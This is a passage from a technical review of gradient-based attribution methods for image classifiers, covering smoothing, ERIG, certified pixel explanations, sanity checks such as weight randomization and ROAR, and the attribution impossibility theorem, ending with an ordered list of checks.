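Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the network without sampling. The user copies the network, replaces each ReLU in the copy with softplus, and computes the map from the copy, while the original still makes the predictions. A softplus map takes no more computation than an ordinary one. For a single neuron, softplus with setting β exactly equals the average of a ReLU over random noise on its input, if the noise follows a logistic distribution with scale 1/β. Their curvature bound is proportional to β, so halving β halves the limit on how far the gradient map can turn.

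However, the softplus copy doesn't compute exactly the same function as the original network. At an input of 0, a ReLU outputs 0, while softplus outputs (ln 2)/β, which is about 0.007 for β = 100 and 0.07 for β = 10. These small offsets pass through later layers and can add up.

Replacing the ReLUs in a trained network can severely reduce its accuracy. Mehrpanah and colleagues did this and measured how far an attack could turn the gradient map. For ResNet-50, the measured sensitivity fell from 0.61 to 0.00, but accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, which is chance level for the ten classes in their data. For the transformer ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 67% to 59%. Keeping the original network for predictions would preserve accuracy, but the map would still come from the altered copy, which in ResNet-50's case can no longer classify images. A larger β would keep the copy closer to the original but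 lose some of the stability. A minimum check is to run the copy on the image and compare its label and score with the original's.

Smoothing also makes the attacker's search easier. The attacks on SqueezeNet and VGG-16 had to use a softplus copy of the network, but an attacker who knows that the user will publish the softplus map can search against that map directly. Reusing images designed against the ReLU map would therefore be too easy a test.

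### Reweighting the gradients

Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), the method Myana and colleagues propose, keeps the original network and the straight path but changes how each rise in output is shared. If δf_k is the change in output over step k of the path, the attribution of feature i is

Σₖ wᵢ,ₖ · δf_k

where the weights at each step add up to 1 over all features. Integrated gradients roughly corresponds to weights proportional to the gradient. An earlier method, Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), uses weights proportional to the squared gradient. ERIG puts the squared gradients through a softmax:

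wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient for feature i and τ is a setting called the temperature. The formula gives the most even weights for which the weighted average of the squared gradients stays above a chosen threshold. As τ rises, the weight goes from being concentrated on the few largest gradients to being spread almost evenly.

Myana and colleagues prove that, if a network's slope and the rate of change of its gradients are both limited, the part of the map's movement caused by changing weights has an upper bound proportional to 1/(2τ). The other part comes from the output rising differently along the path, and its bound does not depend on τ. The researchers can't compute these limits for real networks, so they chose τ by experiment. Maps were unstable when τ was below 3 and stopped distinguishing important pixels from unimportant ones when it was much higher. A value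 of 3 worked across several networks.

The softmax never gives a weight of zero, because exp(0) is 1. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, with both inputs going from 0 to 1, integrated gradients gives (1, 0) because the output does not depend on x₂. With τ = 3, ERIG gives x₁ a weight of e^(1/3)/(e^(1/3) + 1), and the attributions are about (0.58, 0.42). This violates sensitivity (b), the axiom that an irrelevant feature gets zero attribution. The completeness check doesn't detect the violation, because the attributions still add up to 1.

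The problem grows with the number of inputs. If one value in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph has a gradient of 1 and the other 150,527 have a gradient of 0, the first value gets about 0.0009% of the output.

The result also depends on the pixel units. Storing brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides each gradient by 255 and each squared gradient by 65,025. In the two-input example, this makes the split at τ = 3 almost exactly even, although the network computes the same function of the same image. ERIG therefore lacks the affine scale invariance of integrated gradients, and τ = 3 means little unless we know the pixel scale and which output is being explained.

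Squaring removes the sign of the gradient too. As long as the output rises all along the path, every attribution is positive, and the map can't show evidence against the class. Myana and colleagues tested a variant that restores the sign. The maps' overlap with object outlines rose from 0.11–0.16 to 0.18–0.25, where 1 is a perfect match, but the variant was less stable on every network and did worse on every pixel-ranking test. Its signed weights also no longer add up to 1, so it loses completeness.

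### What the 47-fold gain measures

Myana and colleagues report that ERIG improves stability by a factor of about 47 over the next-best method. That figure combines a factor of about 55 on six ImageNet networks with one of about 38 on five networks trained on photographs of pets. To measure stability, they drew 50 random perturbations for each image and kept the largest change in the map.

Two of the three measures in the average use the absolute distance between maps, so any method with small attributions scores better on them. ERIG's attributions are very small: if it spreads an output of 1 evenly over 150,528 values, the map's Euclidean length is only 1/388. Integrated gradients can produce a longer map for the same output, because large positive and negative values can cancel in the total but still add to the length.

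The third measure, relative input stability, divides the percentage change in the map by the percentage change in the image, which removes the effect of scale. The table gives its values for the ImageNet networks, and lower values mean steadier maps. Guided and Blur are versions of integrated gradients that use other paths.

| Network | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Guided | Blur | IDGI | ERIG |
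|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 30.3 | 102.3 | 88.4 | 12.5 | 18.7 | 1.1 |
| EfficientNet | 18.8 | 17.0 | 23.0 | 6.3 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| MobileNetV4 | 23.1 | 24.1 | 30.2 | 9.9 | 16.0 | 2.2 |
| ViT-Base | 20.6 | 12.5 | 20.3 | 7.1 | 15.9 | 4.9 |
| EVA-02 | 134.2 | 16.8 | 21.6 | 11.7 | 13.4 | 1.6 |
| DeiT3 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 49.9 | 9.6 | 13.1 | 0.8 |

ERIG still leads everywhere, but by factors of 1.4 to 13, averaging about 7. On the pet photographs, it led on four of the five networks but came last of the six methods on the fifth, a ViT-B.

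Even this measure may overstate how stable ERIG's maps are. Suppose a map of two pixels changes from (100.1, 100.0) to (100.0, 100.1). The relative change is only 0.1%, but the pixels swap ranks. If the software scales the map so that its lowest value is black and its highest is white, the black pixel turns white and the white pixel turns black. A large, uniform background makes a map look stable on any measure that includes the background, and a map that gave every pixel the same share would score extremely well.

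ERIG's maps seem to have such a background. With τ = 3, a pixel with a gradient of 0.1 gets only 0.3% more weight than a pixel with a gradient of 0. The paper's noise score for ResNet101 also implies that neighbouring attributions fluctuate by about 4 × 10⁻⁹, while an equal share of an output of 1 would be about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per pixel. The stability tests don't include top-k overlap or rank correlation, which the background wouldn't affect.

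Unlike many proposals, ERIG was tested against attacks designed for it. A program searched for perturbations that changed the map without changing the label, taking 100 steps from each of three starting points, for ERIG, integrated gradients and IDGI. On the relative measure, ERIG beat the better of the other two by a factor of about 4 to 63. But the search tried to maximise the angle between the maps before and after the perturbation, and a large, even background keeps that angle small however the rest of the map changes. An attack on the ranking of pixels, or on the map with its average subtracted, would be a harder test.

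ERIG barely improved scores on the tests that rank pixels and then insert or remove them. Its average lead over the strongest rival was 0.44% on ImageNet, and it trailed by 0.40% on the pet photographs. This would be expected if most squared gradients are small compared with τ. The weights would then be nearly equal, with small differences that follow the squared gradients, so the pixels would rank in much the same order as under a method that uses squared gradients directly.

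In the ranking tests, the extra stability didn't make the ordering less accurate, and each step takes only about 25% more time than in integrated gradients. ERIG could therefore serve someone who needs only a ranking of pixels, but its numbers are not a good measure of how much of the output each pixel accounts for.

### Changing the path

A path that avoids regions with erratic gradients might also give a steadier map, but the results in the table are mixed. The blur path, which starts from a blurred image and sharpens it, was 2.3 to 11.5 times steadier than the straight line on the relative measure. It took about six times as long per step because of the blurring. The guided path, which moves pixels with small gradients first, was less steady than the straight line on four of the six networks and about 20 times slower. Both paths explain the original network, but Myana and colleagues did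 not test either against deliberate attacks. They left out the guided path because its map changes in jumps, which rules out a gradient-based search.

*FRInGe* replaces the baseline image with a baseline prediction in which every class has the same probability. It starts from the photograph and gradually changes the image to move the network's prediction towards this uniform distribution. The path is meant to follow the shortest route from the original prediction to the uniform one, under a standard measure of distance between distributions. The method limits how much the prediction and the image can change in each step, and integrates the gradients of the logit along the path. The attributions add up to the change in logit between the photograph and the final image, whose prediction may not be fully uniform.

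FRInGe removes the arbitrary choice between black, grey and blurred baseline images, but it adds another source of instability to the map. With a fixed baseline, a change of size δ in the image shifts each point on the straight line by at most δ. In FRInGe, each step depends on the network's gradients at the previous point, so a small change at the start can make the path end at a different point. Smoothness terms and limits on step size counteract this, but the method doesn't guarantee a steadier map.

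On six ImageNet networks, the clearest gain for *FRInGe* was on Magnitude Aligned Scoring, which considers the size of the attributions as well as their order. It was only competitive on tests that perturb pixels, and its headline results do not include a gain in stability. A better choice of path may still be worth having, but a user who wants stability should measure it separately.

### Training for steadier gradients

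The remaining way to change the map is to change the deployed network so that its gradients are steadier. This avoids the need for a stand-in, but it requires retraining and may change the network's predictions.

Robust attribution regularization (2019) builds the attack into training. At each step, a program looks for the allowed perturbation that most changes the integrated gradients map, and training penalises the size of that change along with the ordinary errors. This is close to adversarial training, in which the program looks for the perturbation that most increases the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. By completeness, the attributions of the loss between an image and its perturbed copy add up to the rise in loss, so penalising their sum instead of their individual sizes would amount to adversarial training. Penalising the sizes is stricter because large positive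 and negative changes can't cancel.

A curvature penalty discourages sharp changes more directly, without searching for a perturbation. The version that Mehrpanah and colleagues tested penalises the squared length of the gradient of the log-probability, which limits the slope rather than the curvature. It made the maps steadier in their experiments, though it could have made them less steady, because a short gradient changes direction more easily than a long one.

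They compared these remedies on Imagenette, a set of ImageNet photographs from ten classes, and ran a new attack on each trained network. Sensitivity measures how far the attack rotated the gradient map, from 0 for no change to 2 for a complete reversal. A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to a rotation of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
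|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| With softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Curvature penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

Training with softplus from the start avoids the collapse caused by swapping it in after training, but lowers accuracy by two to four percentage points. The curvature penalty gave the best accuracy but took about four times as long as ordinary training. All the remedies helped the transformer less than they helped ResNet-50, but the transformer's maps were already much steadier.

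### Larger learning rates

The method in the last row of the table, raising the learning rate, needs no penalty or extra computation. The learning rate is the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that a larger learning rate leads to lower input curvature, in two stages.

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, can't settle in a narrow valley of the loss if its steps are too large, because it overshoots. For a quadratic loss, an earlier result expresses this as

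tr(G) ≤ 2/η

where η is the learning rate and tr(G) measures how strongly the outputs react to changes in the weights. At η = 0.01 the limit is 200, and at η = 0.1 it is 20. Another known inequality then says that the largest input curvature is, approximately, at most tr(G)/c. The quantity c compares the size of the activations in each layer with how sharply they react to the input. A larger learning rate therefore lowers the limit on input curvature, provided c doesn't fall.

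The argument assumes that training is stable and close to convergence, and that the loss is smooth in both the weights and the input. It also assumes that c doesn't fall as the learning rate rises, which the paper checks on a small three-layer network trained on MNIST. The argument describes an average tendency for plain stochastic gradient descent and may fail for adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight.

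The limits also don't prove the conclusion. Limits of 200 at the low learning rate and 20 at the high one are compatible with actual values of 15 and 18, in which case the larger learning rate would give the sharper network. The proof relies on the actual values getting closer to their limits as the learning rate rises, but this doesn't solve the problem, since a larger distance at the low learning rate means lower curvature there. The paper does report that tr(G) closely follows 2/η in practice, so its experiments support the conclusion better than its proof does.

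Those experiments support the claim, with reservations. The larger learning rate cut ResNet-50's sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10 and raised its accuracy by six percentage points. That gain suggests the ordinary learning rate was too low. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose that rate so that the other remedies would also train without diverging. Someone who already tunes the learning rate for accuracy may therefore have much of the benefit.

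Training ViT-B/16 with a single large learning rate was unstable, so its final classification layer needed a rate ten times smaller than the rest of the network. The experiments were also small in scale, with networks trained from scratch, and the paper leaves full ImageNet and pretrained transformers to future work.

The attack may also have been too weak. The search could run without softplus because it used attributions of the log-probability, which has nonzero second derivatives even in a ReLU network. But the logits of a ReLU network are linear within each piece, so those second derivatives came only from the softmax and gave no information about nearby kinks. The search also took only 10 steps. Repeating it with a softplus copy of the network, as in the SqueezeNet attacks, would show whether the larger learning rate removes the kinks' effect or this attack just failed to find it.

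Mehrpanah and colleagues report that the sensitivities of different gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, are highly correlated. The benefit of lower input curvature does not extend to attention maps, which show how much weight a transformer's attention layers give to each image patch. A softmax makes these weights add up to 1. Larger learning rates produce larger weight matrices, which let the attention concentrate on very few patches, and a small perturbation can then move it from one patch to another.

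To test this explanation, they replaced the softmax with a version of attention whose weights need not add up to 1. With one choice of nonlinearity, GELU, larger learning rates made the attention maps steadier too. This supports the explanation, but the change isn't practical for existing transformers because they can't keep their pretrained weights after it. For users of integrated gradients, the relevant result is that the transformer's gradient maps did become steadier, as the table shows.

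### Certifying individual pixels

All the results so far come from attacks that somebody tried. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, instead prove that no small perturbation can change a pixel's status. Earlier certificates gave one number for a whole image, such as the smallest possible top-k overlap, which doesn't say which pixels are safe. Their procedure works pixel by pixel:

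1. Choose a percentage K, a noise level σ and a voting threshold t between 0.5 and 1.
2. Make many copies of the image with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and compute an attribution map for each.
3. In each map, mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
4. Certify a pixel as important if a statistical test shows that it is important with a probability above t. Certify it as unimportant if the same holds for "unimportant". Otherwise, abstain.

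The certificate covers every change to the image whose Euclidean length is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(t)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.15 and t = 0.75, R is about 0.10 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

This radius is small for a photograph. The SqueezeNet tests allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 levels out of 255. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image by that much gives a Euclidean length of about 12, which is 120 times R. In an ordinary image file, changing 666 of the values by one level is enough to leave the certified region. The certificate can cover faint sensor noise in a few places, but not every change too small for a person to notice.

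Within the radius, the guarantee holds for every perturbation, including one designed by someone who knows the procedure, apart from a small error probability that the user sets. What it guarantees is a majority vote. If more than a share t of the noisy maps put a pixel in the top K%, then more than half of the noisy maps around the altered image do so too. (The theorem as printed promises the same certified label, but near the edge of the radius the vote could fall below t and the procedure would abstain.)

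The certificate doesn't cover the size or sign of an attribution, or the order of pixels within the top K%. It also doesn't cover the map of the original image without noise, so this method too explains a smoothed stand-in. The predicted label needs its own certificate.

Anani and colleagues applied the procedure to 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet classifiers. The methods included integrated gradients but not DeepLIFT, although the procedure would work for DeepLIFT too because it needs only the finished maps. The methods that best balanced robustness, localisation and faithfulness were layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the layers by fixed rules, and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and averages the effects. Certification multiplies the computation needed for a map by the number of noisy copies. With 100 copies, integrated gradients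 with 50 steps takes 5,000 gradients, while DeepLIFT needs about 100 backward passes.

A method that always highlights the centre of the picture would have every pixel certified, so the percentage of certified pixels is not enough on its own to rank methods. Anani and colleagues therefore also remove the certified important pixels and measure how far the network's confidence drops. Users also face trade-offs when they choose the settings. Raising t enlarges the radius but leaves more pixels without a certificate. Raising σ also enlarges the radius, but the network performs less well on the noisier images.

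## Checking whether a steady map reflects the model

A method that returned the same picture for every photograph would pass any stability test, but its maps would contain no information about the network. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, is a more realistic example because its output depends on the photograph but not on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some attribution maps for the classifier Inception v3 looked strikingly similar to edge maps.

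Researchers can check whether a map reflects the model in three ways: randomize the network's weights and see whether the map changes, remove the pixels with the highest attributions and measure how the output changes, or train a network whose decisive features they know in advance.

### Randomizing the weights

A network's weights contain what it has learned from its training data. Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random numbers and recomputed the map for the same image. If the map stays the same, it doesn't depend on what the network learned, so the method can't help anyone find a fault in the trained network.

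The cascading version of the test randomizes the output layer first and works down towards the pixels, in 17 stages for Inception v3. Another version randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others as they were. A separate test uses networks trained on shuffled labels until they reproduce those labels for more than 95% of the training images. Such a network can only memorize its training images, so it does no better than chance on new ones.

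The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed these tests. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps hardly changed however many layers were random. (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a programming error behind part of this result, but they confirmed that the maps ignore the last layer.)

For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. In the map for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation between absolute attributions reflected this similarity. With signed attributions, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Maps from networks trained on shuffled labels also still showed the digit, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

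### Why the outline remains visible

Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Random weights scramble the gradient, but with a black baseline the other factor is the photograph itself. For a linear model with weights wᵢ, the attribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so random weights produce a noisy copy of the image. (The paper prints half this value, which would violate completeness.)

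A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a share b of a digit's pixels is black, the strokes have uniform brightness, and two networks have unrelated random gradients that are equally likely to be positive or negative. Black pixels get zero in both maps, so they tie for last place when we rank the pixels by absolute attribution. If tied pixels share their average rank, Spearman's correlation between the maps is about

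3b / (3b + (1 − b)²)

When 80% of the pixels are black, the rank correlation between the two networks' absolute attributions is 0.98, although the networks have nothing in common. With signed attributions, the black pixels fall in the middle of both rankings and the correlation is about 0. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment, multiplying a fixed image by random vectors, and found that the structure of the image dominates the result, especially in sparse images such as digits. They expect the same of DeepLIFT, which also multiplies by the difference from the baseline.

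An early dispute concerned the signs of the attributions. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that untrained networks produce explanations similar to those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly replied in *A Note about* (2018) that integrated gradients does respond to the weights if the signs are kept. Under each map they also printed the sum of the attributions, which approximates the difference in logit between the digit and the black baseline. This information is lost when software scales every map to the same range. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge the loss but contend that it does not affect how people perceive the picture.

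The attributions depend on the model's weights, but a picture of their absolute values may show little more than the photograph. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports the first claim. For integrated gradients on Inception, the rank correlation dropped close to zero once the last layer was randomized, and it stayed there.

### DeepLIFT and the last layers

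Sixt and colleagues tested DeepLIFT and seven other methods that change the rules of backpropagation, using 200 images per network. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two ImageNet classifiers, DeepLIFT was the only one that passed. PatternAttribution, which had passed all the tests with shifted inputs, failed.

They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches and equals 1 for identical maps. The failing methods produced almost the same map for both classes, with SSIM very close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

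Several of these methods fail because they pass back only positive amounts, so each layer multiplies the credit by a matrix with no negative entries. Multiplying by many such matrices turns almost every starting vector towards the same direction. Take the matrix [2, 1; 1, 2], and let the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for the classes "cat" and "dog". The angle between them shrinks from 90 degrees to 37 after one layer, 13 after two and 4 after three. After enough layers, the map is the same for either class, apart from its scale.

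Negative entries can prevent this. If the second layer's matrix is [2, −1; −1, 2] instead, the angle returns to 90 degrees. DeepLIFT's Linear rule lets positive and negative contributions influence each other in this way. When Sixt and colleagues changed the rule to keep them separate, DeepLIFT failed like the others. Their argument concerns the version of the rule that allows this interaction, but it should also hold for software that implements only Rescale, because Rescale also passes credit back through signed weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* also found that DeepLIFT and DeepLIFT SHAP respond to random weights.

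### Objections to the randomization test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept the test as a yes-or-no check but object to using it to rank methods. In such a ranking, a larger change in the map counts as a better result, which favours noisy maps. They prove that uncorrelated noise gives the lowest expected SSIM, provided that patches of the maps from before and after randomization do not tend to vary in opposite directions.

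A random number generator would therefore get an excellent score. Running it twice on the trained network would reveal the problem, because the two maps would differ. But this check doesn't detect a noisy gradient map, which is the same each time.

The other objection is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, random layers above them can't respond to it either, so a faithful map should assign the grass no attribution before or after randomization. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the 1,000 logits still correlated with their original values.

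Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron has equal numbers of strong and weak inputs, the strong ones are at least ten times as large, and all the weights are random. If the strong inputs' total contribution is positive, the paper's theorem implies that the weak inputs have at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure, and a method whose map changes completely may be adding noise.

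### Removing the highest-ranked pixels

Randomization tests show whether a method responds to the weights at all. Removal tests check whether the pixels with high attributions affect the trained network's output. Ancona and colleagues ran this kind of test on random sets of features to compare Rescale with integrated gradients, and Kiourti and colleagues call the score from such a test fidelity.

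Binder and colleagues tested three networks by removing regions instead of scattered pixels. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 regions that had the highest average attribution, one at a time, with patches from a blurred copy. The score fell substantially faster when the attributions came from guided backpropagation or several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation than when they came from the plain gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients.

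Guided backpropagation therefore did well on this check despite failing the randomization test, possibly because it highlights edges, and blurring an object's edges lowers the score of almost any class the object might belong to. Most ImageNet photographs show only one kind of object, and Sixt and colleagues point out that this hides a method's failure to distinguish classes. A removal test should therefore include an edge detector as a control. If removing the detected edges lowers the class score just as much, doing well on the test is not evidence that the map reflects the network.

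The other difficulty is choosing what to fill the removed patches with, since an unnatural-looking image can lower the score by itself. Blurring a patch keeps its colours and is less conspicuous, but it removes mainly texture. A result that holds for only one kind of filling is weak evidence about the network.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to deal with the unnatural images that removing pixels creates. The experimenter blanks out the highest-ranked pixels in every image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how far its accuracy falls. Retraining makes blanked-out pixels a normal part of the network's input. If accuracy hardly falls, the removed pixels contained little information that the remaining ones lacked.

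Sixt and colleagues report that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did equally badly in this test, and both did worse than removing pixels at random. This counts against integrated gradients, but the test also failed to distinguish it from guided backpropagation, whose maps do not depend on the last layer.

A more basic problem with ROAR is that it measures a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A correct map gives the first pixel all the credit. When ROAR removes that pixel and retrains, the new network learns to use the second pixel and accuracy stays the same, so the correct map gets a bad score.

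The shape of the blanked-out area may also reveal the class. If a method ranks the strokes of a digit highest, the blanked-out pixels trace the digit, and a new network can learn to recognize it from that shape. Pixels removed at random give no such clue. This could help explain how a method that finds the object can do worse than a random ranking, although it doesn't show that this happened to integrated gradients. ROAR is therefore better suited to finding where a dataset contains useful information than to judging a map of one network.

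### Networks with known answers

If a test has a known answer, we don't have to guess what the correct map looks like. Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), put two objects in the same image, such as a digit and a shape. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Given the same image, a good method should highlight the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

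Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps for the trained networks looked different from their maps for a random network. Guided backpropagation therefore passed this test, although it had failed an earlier one based on the same idea. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the outcome of a randomization test depends on the task as well as the method.

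The simulated DNA and the networks with a planted backdoor provide the same kind of evidence about integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. As in the DNA experiment, the network may use features other than those that determine the label. If triangles appear slightly higher than squares, a network trained to name the shape could rely on position. The experimenter should therefore change the supposedly irrelevant features and confirm that the output stays the same.

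A good result on a planted object also transfers only partly to other networks. The object has a clear boundary and a single meaning, whereas a dog-breed classifier may use a combination of fur, ears and background. Finding a planted feature is therefore only a minimum requirement for a method, though missing one is reason for concern.

### The impossibility theorem

Users often want to infer more from an attribution, for example that brightening a pixel would raise the score or that the network ignores a watermark. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions alone don't justify such conclusions for a large class of methods.

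The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and a limited form of linearity. If the output is a sum of functions of single features, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, then each feature's attribution must depend only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions. With a single baseline, the two conditions together determine the attributions for such a sum:

φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ)

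The attribution φᵢ depends on the function's values at only two points, the image and the baseline. The function can take any values in between, including close to the image. The table shows three functions of one pixel's brightness x, with a baseline of 0 and an image value of 0.5.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 0.45 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 0.55 | Attribution at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
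| x | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 1.5x − 2.5·ReLU(x − 0.4) | 0 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| −0.25x + 1.25·ReLU(x − 0.4) | 0 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The first two functions have the same attribution, but brightening the pixel slightly raises the first and lowers the second. The third has an attribution of zero, although it changes as fast as the first does near the image. DeepLIFT gives the same attributions because there is only one input.

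Suppose a user sees the attribution 0.5 and has to say whether brightening the pixel would raise the output. A user who relies only on the attribution will answer "yes" with the same probability, p, for both functions. That answer is right with probability p for the first function and 1 − p for the second. The two probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the attribution and guessed.

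Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any two kinds of behaviour near the image. They call the worst-case probability of a right answer "specificity" for networks with one behaviour and "sensitivity" for networks with the other, and prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The proof has two main assumptions. First, the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. A black image normally does, unless the pixel itself is nearly black. Second, the family of networks must be rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour near the image with a simple piecewise linear function farther away. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

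Misreading zero has practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values close to zero that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The third function shows why this conclusion doesn't follow.

The theorem concerns what a user can infer from a method's result, and integrated gradients satisfies its two conditions. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise it as saying that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That description better fits *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can meet three demands at once, including faithfulness and stability. The proof starts from the fact that equally good models can rank the features differently.

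### Does it matter for trained networks?

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may rarely produce a network like the second function. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore consider an average over simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. They state that at x = 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of the models.

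This result, as printed, seems to need the extra condition that the baselines average zero. For n = 2 and two equally weighted baselines of −0.8 and 0.8, the signs disagree for about 31% of the models. But with a single baseline of 0.8, which also meets the printed conditions, they disagree for only about 2%. An attribution can therefore be a good guide to the slope when the baseline is close to the input, but the usual baselines for photographs are far from the input.

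Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of which contained images (MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10). For 20 test examples per network, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and measured the effect directly. They then checked whether the attribution had predicted the direction of the effect and whether it had predicted a large effect.

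Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model around the input) did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On the images, no method did much better than guessing.

Part of the failure on the tabular data may come from the test's assumption that a positive attribution means increasing the feature raises the output. If the baseline is the feature's average and the feature is below it, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is negative, so even a linear model with a positive weight gives a negative attribution. This fits the finding that a baseline of minimum values generally worked better than one of averages. A black baseline avoids this problem for images, but the results there were still poor.

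The main limitation of the image test is that it changed single pixels, ten per image. People usually want to know about a region, such as an ear or a watermark, and summing attributions over a region could cancel some of the errors. The experiment didn't test this, so it gives a strong reason to distrust attributions for single pixels but a weaker reason to distrust totals for regions.

### What escapes the theorem

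The gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. The limitation also doesn't apply to linear models, because they behave the same way near the image as everywhere else. For other questions, the user can change the image and run the network again.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple L of the change in the input. Suppose a pixel can change by up to δ, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least ε on the output. With n randomly chosen values of the pixel, the probability of detecting the effect is

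1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, δ = 5% and ε = 1%, five runs detect the effect with a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that can vary independently. For a ten-pixel watermark, roughly 20,000 runs are needed to raise the probability above 90%. But testing only what happens when a plain background replaces the watermark takes one additional run.

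The theorem doesn't change what an attribution literally means. For all three functions in the table, setting the pixel to its baseline value of 0 changes the output by exactly the attribution. When many pixels interact, the attribution no longer exactly equals this change for each pixel, so removal tests are still useful.

Steadiness can conflict with the user's purpose. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that attribution methods whose maps change continuously can fail to show how to change a prediction when the image is near the decision boundary, because the change needed switches abruptly there.

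All these checks also assume an honest network, since whoever controls a network can alter it to produce misleading maps.

### The order of the checks

The cheapest checks should come first, because a clear failure makes the later ones unnecessary.

1. Write down the conclusion you want to draw from the map. If it concerns a specific change to the image, make that change and run the network. For very small changes, use the gradient.
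2. Check that the attributions add up, and for integrated gradients, double the number of steps.
3. Compute the map for a different class. If it looks the same, find out whether the method ignores the last layers or the network really uses the same evidence for both classes.
4. Randomize the last layer and then the whole network, and compare the signed maps. Treat the result as pass or fail. As a control, multiply the image's difference from the baseline by random numbers, which shows how much of the outline comes from the photograph alone.
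5. If you can train a network of the same type, give it a task with a known decisive feature. Confirm that it uses the feature by changing it, then see whether the map finds it.
6. Run the stability test on the network and images you want to explain.
7. Remove the highlighted regions from those images, using at least two kinds of filling. Compare the drop in the score with the drop after removing equally large regions chosen at random or by an edge detector.
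8. Retrain on altered images only if you also want to know where the dataset contains useful information. This takes the most computation and says the least about the original network.
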